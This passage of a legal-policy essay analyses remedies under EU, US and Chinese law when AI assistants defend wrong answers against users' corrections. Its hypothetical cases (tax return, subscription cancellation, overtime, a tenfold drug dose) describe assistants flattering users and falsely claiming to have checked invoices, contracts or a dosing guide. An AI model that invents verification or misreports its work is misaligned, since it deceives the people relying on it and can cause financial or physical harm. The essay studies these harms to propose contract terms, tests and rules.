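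Complainants must give their names. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused party can see the file when defending itself in a parallel channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The same might happen with an employee's complaint. The AI Office also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool for eligible people with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer.

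PPC Land also describes the AI Office's new powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These penalties would put pressure on a provider that was slow to hand over evidence, but none of the money would go to the injured person. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, from the Act's preamble, says that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people adversely affected by AI systems. That is optimistic about the forecast case, in which the firm may get nothing in some countries.

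National law may fill part of the gap. German law, for example, lets people recover damages for losses caused by the breach of a statute meant to protect them. A claimant could argue that the manipulation ban is such a statute, but a firm would have difficulty making that argument because the ban is meant to protect human beings.

### Consumer bodies and consumers' own claims

Article 11a of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to proportionate and effective remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. EU countries set the conditions and may consider how serious the practice was and how much damage it did. A consumer who wants money would therefore start with Article 11a. Authorities or consumer bodies can seek an order to stop the practice, but that order protects other people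 and does not compensate her.

Consumer bodies designated by an EU country can bring representative actions, suing on behalf of many consumers at once for an order, money or both. The European Commission's *Article 110* shows that the AI Act is now on the list of laws these actions can enforce. A consumer body could therefore sue over a prohibited assistant without waiting for a regulator. To claim money, it would still need a legal basis for compensating the consumers, and it could not claim on behalf of a firm.

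The proposed Digital Fairness Act would simplify some of these claims. Under its Article 5(4)(c), a breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog). A subscriber who could not find the required termination button could then rely on the general ban without proving that the button's absence changed her decision. She would still need to prove her loss.

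### Public and private claims in the United States

The FTC can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. It can then ask a court for refunds if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This process is quicker if the company also broke the federal law on online subscriptions. In either case, customers depend on the FTC to act for them.

State attorneys general can often seek refunds and penalties under their own consumer laws. They may be a better choice for a local firm with a small loss, though they too decide which cases to bring. Private claimants have more control. Many states let consumers sue over deceptive practices, and a few let businesses do so. Firms can also bring contract and negligence claims, subject to the provider's liability cap. American litigants can generally demand relevant documents from each other before trial,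 which would help a firm get system instructions and complaint records. Most European courts offer much narrower access.

### A sole trader and her tax return

An illustrator in an EU country pays €20 a month for a personal plan with an AI assistant and earns about €28,000 a year from her business. She asks the assistant to prepare her tax return, and it counts an €8,000 invoice twice. When she points this out, it replies that it has compared the invoices with her bank statements and found two payments, although it made no such comparison. She files the return and, at a combined rate of 30% for tax and contributions, pays €2,400 too much.

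The false report is manipulation under most philosophical accounts. The sequence is easy to follow because the illustrator herself made the correction, made the decision and paid the tax. A bank statement showing one payment of €8,000 proves her correction was right. The difficult question is whether she was acting as a consumer.

The name of the plan does not decide whether the illustrator is a consumer. She was preparing figures for her business, which is a professional purpose, but she could argue that she bought the subscription mainly for recipes, travel and letters to her landlord. In a 2023 case about a loan with mixed purposes (C-570/21), the Court of Justice held that a borrower can be a consumer under the unfair contract terms directive if the professional purpose is not predominant. The illustrator could ask a court to apply the same approach to her subscription. This would help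 her more with a complaint about how the provider sold the plan than with one about a reply on business tax.

Even if she is a consumer, accepting the wrong total was not a decision about the assistant as a product. Her better argument is that the provider advertised a service that "checks your tax return" while knowing that the assistant invented checks, and that she subscribed because of this claim. She could then ask for compensation under the national version of Article 11a. A separate EU law on digital services (Directive 2019/770) might entitle her to a price reduction if the service did not match its description. During a subscription, the provider must prove that the service matched the contract. The most she could recover this way for one year is €240.

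Her loss also depends on when she notices the error. If she can still amend the return, she gets the €2,400 back and loses only the accountant's fee, say €250. If the deadline has passed, she loses the €2,400, about 9% of her annual earnings. The AI Act protects her because she is a human being, whatever her purpose. But neither sum is likely to count as significant harm unless it pushes her into serious debt.

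She can complain under Article 85 for free. A lawsuit over €250 is hardly worthwhile, though a small-claims court might suit a loss of €2,400. If 2,000 subscribers who were clearly consumers each lost €250 in the same way, a representative action for €500,000 would make more sense.

### An administrator and 50 seats

A company pays €30 a month for each of the 50 employees who use a workplace assistant. The contract runs until 31 December and renews for a year unless the company gives 30 days' notice. On 20 November the office administrator tells the assistant, which also handles the provider's billing, to cancel all 50 seats. The assistant replies that she is too late because the contract requires 60 days' notice. She objects that it requires 30. The assistant thanks her for her attention to detail and falsely claims to have checked the signed contract and found that it requires 60. She gives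 up, and the contract renews at a cost of 50 × €30 × 12, or €18,000.

This case is much easier to prove than the forecast case. The contract shows who was right, the administrator's decision was about the provider's own product, and the provider gained from the error. But the customer is a business, so EU consumer law does not protect it, and the AI Act's ban probably does not cover its loss.

The company's best route is the contract. If the terms allow customers to cancel through the assistant, the administrator's first message may have been valid notice, sent 11 days before the 1 December deadline. The provider could argue that she withdrew it, but the company would answer that the provider cannot rely on a withdrawal it obtained with a false statement about the contract. Many legal systems have a rule of good faith, misrepresentation or estoppel (which stops a party from going back on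 what it led another to believe) that supports this answer.

The amount is less certain. If emails show that the company planned to cancel every seat, its loss is €18,000, perhaps minus the value of any use it made of the service. If it planned to keep 20 seats, only the other 30, worth €10,800, are in dispute. Unlike in the forecast case, a liability cap equal to a year's fees would not matter, because the cap and the full loss are both €18,000.

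If the company were in Boston and paid the same amounts in dollars, it could also sue under Massachusetts' law on dealings between businesses. It might recover up to $54,000, three times its loss, if the violation was knowing or wilful. The provider would argue that nobody there knew about the false reply, but a record of similar complaints would greatly weaken that argument. The FTC might also take an interest if many small firms had the same experience, because the dispute would be about nothing more complicated than a notice period.

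### An HR assistant and unpaid overtime

The care worker whose payslip leaves out six hours of overtime can claim her wages without proving manipulation, but causation matters if she misses a deadline. Suppose her contract requires employees to raise pay claims within three months. She objects in January, believes the assistant's false report, and does not check her pay again until the end of the year. By then the employer has underpaid her by €120 a month, or €1,440 in total.

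On a strict reading, she can recover only the last three months, or €360, and loses €1,080. Her January message may let her recover another €120, because she sent it to the helpdesk her employer told her to use. For the remaining €960, she has to show that she missed the deadline because of the false report. A court would ask whether she would otherwise have complained each month. If she had successfully challenged two earlier payslips, that would be good evidence that she would have. If she never opened her payslips after January, the employer could argue that she would have missed the error anyway. She could reply that the assistant had told her there was nothing to look for.

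The employer has the time records, the payroll data and probably the conversation, so she should keep her own note of her shifts and a copy of the messages. If a works council or union found that the same fault had affected 80 workers for a year, the unpaid wages would come to €115,200. That is enough to justify hiring a lawyer, though her €1,440 alone may not be.

She can take her wage claim to a labour court and, in some countries, ask a labour inspectorate to act. A data protection authority can deal with the employer's failure to correct her records. A national AI Act authority could look at how the employer used the assistant, but a €960 loss to one worker would seldom count as significant harm. The UCPD does not apply, because she was not buying anything. In the United States, federal wage law usually doubles the unpaid overtime she can recover, unless the employer shows that it acted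 in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it had complied.

### A clinic assistant and a wrong dose

A nurse at a private clinic asks an assistant to work out a dose. The prescription is 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the patient weighs 60 kg, so the correct dose is 30 mg. The assistant answers 300 mg. The nurse tells it that the decimal point is in the wrong place. The assistant praises her caution and says it has confirmed 300 mg in the clinic's dosing guide, which it has not opened. She gives the patient 300 mg. He spends three weeks in hospital and loses €9,000 in earnings. His further treatment costs €16,000, and a court values his pain and lasting kidney damage at €30,000. His losses total €55,000.

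The patient can sue the clinic for careless treatment even though he never spoke to the assistant. The clinic is generally responsible for its nurse's mistakes at work, and whether the assistant manipulated the nurse hardly matters to this claim. The prescription and the patient's weight prove the correct dose. A medical expert would have to show that the overdose caused the kidney damage, which might be difficult if the patient already had kidney disease.

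The false report matters when the clinic tries to pass the cost on to the provider. The clinic would argue that the nurse found the error and gave up on correcting it only because of that report. The provider would argue that its terms excluded clinical use, that a tenfold overdose should have alarmed any nurse, and that the clinic had no second person checking doses. If a court gave the provider 30% of the responsibility, the provider would pay €16,500 and the clinic €38,500. The provider's share could be much larger if it had sold the assistant for dose calculations.

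The patient may also have a claim against the provider under the new Product Liability Directive, if the provider placed the assistant on the market after 9 December 2026. Once he has made a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the assistant was defective or that the defect caused his harm, he only has to show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, though the provider can rebut the presumption.

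A serious injury is significant harm under the AI Act, and the exception for hallucinations is weaker in health care. An authority would still need evidence that the assistant used a deceptive technique and that the provider or the clinic should have foreseen the danger. Software intended for calculating doses may be a medical device. If it is, the complaint would go to a national authority. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover AI systems under the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and the medical device law is one of these. The Act's high-risk duties for such devices do not start until August 2028, but its ban on manipulation already applies.

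The nurse may face disciplinary action. Her first message is her best evidence that she knew the correct dose, but it also shows she gave 300 mg after noticing the danger. She had a stronger duty than the analyst to ask another person, because a mistake could injure someone within minutes. An employer that told its nurses to rely on the assistant and removed the second check would share the blame.

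### How the cases compare

In the table, "likely" means the route would probably succeed on the facts given, "arguable" means it could go either way, and "unlikely" means it would probably fail. The ratings in the American column are for the same events happening in the United States. None of the ratings in the table covers whether a busy authority would take up the case.

| Case | AI Act ban | EU consumer law | US Section 5 | Private claim |
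|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trader's tax return | Unlikely: loss small or recoverable | Arguable: mixed use; needs a misleading sales claim | Arguable: false check, small loss | Arguable: depends on what the provider promised |
| Administrator's 50 seats | Unlikely: only a company lost money | Unlikely: business customer | Likely: false statement blocked a cancellation | Likely: provider misstated its own contract |
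| Care worker's overtime | Unlikely: loss seldom significant | Unlikely: she bought nothing | Unlikely: wage law fits better | Likely: employer owes the wages |
| Clinic patient's dose | Arguable: serious injury, but technique disputed | Unlikely: nurse acted professionally | Arguable: if sold for dosing | Likely: patient can sue the clinic |
| Forecast case | Unlikely: only the firm lost money | Unlikely: business customer | Arguable: false check, but one firm's loss | Unlikely: no proven promise, and a low cap |

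## Closing the gaps by contract, settings and new law

An organisation that buys a workplace assistant can prevent many of these disputes before any law changes. It can require evidence in the contract of how the assistant handles corrections, and it can set its own rules that let staff settle a disagreement without winning an argument. New law would matter most to buyers with little bargaining power, but several current proposals would not help the firm in the forecast case.

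### Terms a buyer could ask for

Providers' standard business terms usually leave the risk of wrong answers with the customer. A buyer could ask for terms like these:

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Tests | "Before launch and after every change of model, the provider will run 400 test tasks that the customer has approved. In 200 of them the tester will correct a real error. In the other 200 the tester will object to a correct answer. The provider will report the two results separately, and will report every false statement about a check." |
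| Records | "The provider will keep conversations, system instructions, model versions and records of opened files for 18 months, and will give the customer copies within ten working days." |
| Model changes | "The provider will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model. If the new version does worse in the tests, the customer may leave and recover any fees it has paid in advance." |
| Defended errors | "If a user correctly points out an error and the assistant defends it with a false statement about what it has checked, the provider will pay for the resulting loss, up to five times the annual fee. The exclusion of indirect losses does not apply." |

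The tests need to include both real errors and mistaken objections. An assistant that always gives way would score 100% on real errors and 0% on mistaken objections, so a buyer who tested only real errors would choose the most sycophantic product. The tester should also object up to three times, because GPT-4's tactics changed as the consultants persisted. If 400 tasks produce no false statements, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 false statements in 10,000 disputed answers.

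Buyers should see some results before they set a pass mark. In the 2025 experiments on training models against sycophancy, even models trained with the better method accepted at most 80% of correct suggestions. Those suggestions were tentative, so models may accept a clear correction with a source more often, but vendors might not bid on a contract that requires 99%.

Keeping records for eighteen months would cover a forecast that an analyst makes in November but the firm can't judge until the next year's accounts close. The employer would need a good reason under the GDPR to keep staff messages that long, and should limit who can read them. Employees who expect managers to search their conversations for mistakes may stop putting objections in writing.

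The liability clause would raise the limit in the forecast case from €6,000 to €30,000, still only a fifth of the firm's loss. A 40-person firm probably could not negotiate even that increase. It could instead ask providers for existing test results, or ask its trade association to run the tests once for all members.

### Working practices and their evidence

According to Walsh, the consultant study advises companies to train staff to recognise persuasive tactics, check facts outside the chat, ask for neutral, academic replies, and run "judge agents", models that criticise another model's output. The study did not test this advice, so the evidence for it is indirect.

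Checking an assistant's claims outside the chat has the best evidence behind it. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust an unreliable assistant only when they found out the correct answers. A workable rule is to object once, then open the source. Under that rule, the analyst would have opened the ledger after the first reply instead of reading on to the third.

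The employer could try a neutral setting with little effort by adding an instruction such as: "When a user disputes an answer, quote the passage that settles the point and say whether the answer changes. Do not praise the user. Do not report a check unless you have just made it." This should remove some of the flattery and excess data, but an assistant can fail to follow the instruction, and a false statement may be more convincing in a sober tone than with compliments.

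A second model can help if it sees the source documents and not the first assistant's arguments. The conspiracy experiment is somewhat encouraging, since a second instance of the same model undid the false beliefs that the first had created, but two copies of one model may also make the same mistake. False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 forecasts contain an error, and the second model flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct forecasts. Staff would get about 58 warnings, only eight of them right, and might soon ignore them all.

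The employer should also say in writing that staff may overrule the assistant. The rule could read, "An employee who can point to a source may change the assistant's answer without its agreement. We will not penalise her for the time this takes, or for an honest mistake." Nobody has tested whether such a rule reduces errors. Its main benefit is to remove a reason for employees to give in to the assistant, and it would also make it harder for the employer to blame someone for being slow. The rule should require a short note of the disagreement, because employees will sometimes overrule a correct answer. In the forecast case, the managing director would have learned of the possible duplicate from that note before he spent anything.

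### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and human agency among the five. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows, so the false report of a ledger check would clearly violate it. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows the model to raise considerations the user has overlooked but forbids it to treat its prediction of her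 eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

An assistant that followed these principles could tell the analyst why it believed the two lines were separate, and would not have to agree with her. By default, OpenAI wants the model to be objective and not to guess that someone would prefer a more welcome answer. In February 2025, it similarly wanted models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

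The protection is weaker when another company builds the assistant. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI promises never to use system instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. Explicit instructions can also override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. In its earlier Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to mislead users by quietly applying a developer's instructions, unless the developer had marked them as confidential. A buyer should therefore ask the assistant's provider what instructions it adds.

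### Whether a published aim can support a deception claim

Suppose a firm reads the Model Spec, buys an assistant from OpenAI and then receives a false report of a ledger check from it. OpenAI could answer that it never promised the assistant would always follow the Spec. It writes that the Spec "is not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to behave differently.

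That is a good defence against a claim based on the Spec alone. Under Article 6 of the UCPD, a trader's breach of a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, not aspirational. It is doubtful whether one company's own document counts as a code of conduct, but the distinction between firm and aspirational commitments is still a useful guide. An American appeals court applied a similar distinction in 2017 when it rejected investors' claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived them through its ethics code, because it considered such codes inherently aspirational.

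OpenAI commits itself more firmly in other passages. It uses the term "public commitments" for its promise about system instructions and for its stated intention to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. Both concern the company's own conduct, so its internal records could prove them false. A single false report to one analyst would not support a deception claim, but evidence that OpenAI had rewarded certain replies because they kept users arguing would.

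The disclaimer may also fail if customers never see it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, describes developers as promising compliance and finds significant gaps. Some buyers may also read the Spec as a promise of compliance. A salesperson who tells a customer that "our assistant follows the Model Spec" is making a claim about the product, and the customer can rely on that claim instead of the document.

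The Spec may be more useful for proving what a provider knew. OpenAI has released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. If a provider's tests show that its assistant claims to have run checks it never ran, the provider can hardly argue that the next such claim was unforeseeable. A buyer who wants certainty should copy the Spec's passage on honesty into the contract as a warranty.

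### Extending unfair-practice rules to small firms

EU legislators could extend the proposed Digital Fairness Act to business customers with fewer than 50 employees. That would include the firm in the forecast case, which, like a consumer, cannot test an assistant or rewrite its terms. A single limit would also remove the differences between German, French and Italian law. However, many providers are small firms too, and they would bear the cost of protecting customers who may know more about software than the providers do.

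The extension would also do little about corrections unless legislators changed the rule on transactional decisions.

The DSA Observatory proposes broader consumer protection that would cover all influences, designs and interactions people encounter online. It would ban design that serves the provider's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy. The Observatory argues that existing rules address isolated decisions but not the incentives behind them. If extended to small firms, this approach could remove the need to identify a purchase. But it might not cover the forecast case, because the provider gained nothing from the wrong total.

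### A lower harm threshold in the AI Act

BEUC wants EU law to protect consumers from unfair practices regardless of the harm they cause. Legislators could apply the same idea to the AI Act by deleting the word "significant" from the manipulation ban. Authorities could then act against a payroll assistant that costs thousands of workers €80 each, without first deciding whether small losses add up to significant harm.

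The main difficulty with lowering the threshold is the size of the penalties. A fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover suits a practice that seriously harms people, and if it also covered lesser harms, courts might read the rest of the ban more narrowly. A separate offence with smaller fines would be more proportionate. A lower threshold also would not help the firm in the forecast case unless legislators specified that company losses count.

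### Loyalty, care and a right not to be manipulated

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies holding people's data to act against the interests of those who trust them. A similar duty for assistants would be most useful where the provider profits from the user's mistake, as when an assistant argues against cancelling a subscription.

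At work, it is unclear whom the provider should be loyal to. The employer pays for the HR assistant, but the care worker needs it to admit that her payslip is wrong. Companies also owe duties to their shareholders, an objection Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019 to an earlier proposal of this kind. Even an entirely loyal provider can sell an assistant that defends bad forecasts.

A duty of care fits that problem better, because breach depends on whether the company took reasonable precautions. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators want such a duty for AI firms. A provider that never tested how its assistant responds to corrections might be in breach. But the draft bill would override state AI laws, so users in states with stricter rules could lose more than they gain.

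A general right not to be manipulated would protect the analyst, the care worker and the private subscriber, whether or not they count as consumers. But Sunstein, who supports a moral right of this kind, warned in a 2021 article that a legal right could be vague and too broad. Philosophical accounts of manipulation differ even on whether it includes flooding someone with accurate data, and a provider could not know in advance which account a judge would prefer. Sunstein therefore suggested starting with bans on particular practices.

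### Liability for AI developers

In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

There is a good case for such a law when the victim has no contract with the developer. If an accountancy practice gives its client a forecast that an assistant wrongly defended, the client could not have negotiated with the developer or tested the model. The developer can do something about the problem, and liability would give it a reason to act.

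As with product liability, the objection is that a wrong figure can cause losses at one business after another. It is also uncertain whether the CLAIM Act would cover a client's losses when an assistant tells the firm's analyst something false. The firm in the forecast case was the customer, so it might not count as a third party. Its recovery would then still depend on its contract and the liability cap.

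The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors seem to have more dramatic events in mind than a wrong forecast. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The announcement mentions civil penalties and emergency powers, but not compensation.

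### China's measures on human-like AI

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI ban emotional manipulation by services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, such as companion chatbots. Work assistants that do not offer this kind of interaction fall outside the measures, and an occasional compliment would be unlikely to change that. The measures might apply to an office assistant that had a name and a personality and asked about the user's worries every morning.

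The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also prohibited using misleading information to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. That wording fits the false ledger report quite well and does not require significant harm. A European legislator could borrow it and drop the limit to emotional services, but would have to define "unreasonable decision", because the analyst's decision to trust a reported check was arguably reasonable.

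### Why a rule against arguing would reward sycophancy

Any rule that penalises an assistant for disagreeing gives its provider a reason to make it agree. Suppose users object to 1,000 answers, 700 times correctly and 300 times wrongly, and a provider pays €100 whenever its assistant rejects a correct objection. If the assistant always gives way, the provider pays nothing, even though the assistant accepts all 300 wrong objections. If the assistant judges 90% of each kind correctly, it accepts only 30 wrong objections, but the provider pays €7,000 for the 70 correct ones it rejects.

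Charging €100 for each wrong objection that the assistant accepts would fix the incentive. The assistant that always gives way would then cost €30,000, and the better one €10,000. A contract can include such a charge, but liability law would seldom impose one, because a user who insisted on a wrong figure can hardly sue the provider for agreeing with her.

Sycophancy is already common enough to make this a practical concern. Anthropic found it in 25% of conversations about relationships, according to figures quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. If a workplace assistant changed every number that someone disputed, the firm would end up with the figures its most stubborn employee believed.

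### A narrower rule

A rule could leave disagreement alone and prohibit specific conduct after a correction:

> After a user disputes an answer, an assistant must not falsely state or imply that it has made a check or consulted a source. It must not invent a deadline or penalty, or discourage the user from asking someone else. The provider is responsible if it knew, or reasonable tests would have shown, that its assistant does these things.

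The rule would protect anyone who uses an assistant, including employees and firms. A breach would not require a purchase or significant harm, so the fines should be much lower than those for breaking the AI Act's bans. The provider would have to produce its record of the check the assistant claimed to have made. An authority would not need to decide whether the user's correction was right, because the rule would prohibit a false report even when the answer is correct. The rule would give the provider no reason to make the assistant concede, as long as the assistant is honest about what it has done.

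The third reply in the forecast case, with its invented ledger check, would fall under this rule. If tests showed that the assistant often invented checks when users objected, the provider would be responsible, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose an engineer tells an assistant that a steel bracket can carry 1,200 kg. The assistant opens the manufacturer's data sheet, quotes the limit of 800 kg and gives the page. The engineer objects three times, and each time the assistant repeats the limit and suggests asking the manufacturer. The narrower rule rightly allows this exchange, which a rule against persistent argument might punish.

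This rule would leave some bad conduct lawful. The assistant that defended a thirty-day notice period with irrelevant clauses would not break it, and neither would one that exhausted the analyst with accurate tables. But in both cases the user still has a reason to open the document and settle the matter, whereas a false report of a check removes that reason.

Providers might respond by training assistants never to mention checks, even real ones, which would deprive users of useful information. They could instead label each reported check with a link to the file and the time the assistant opened it.
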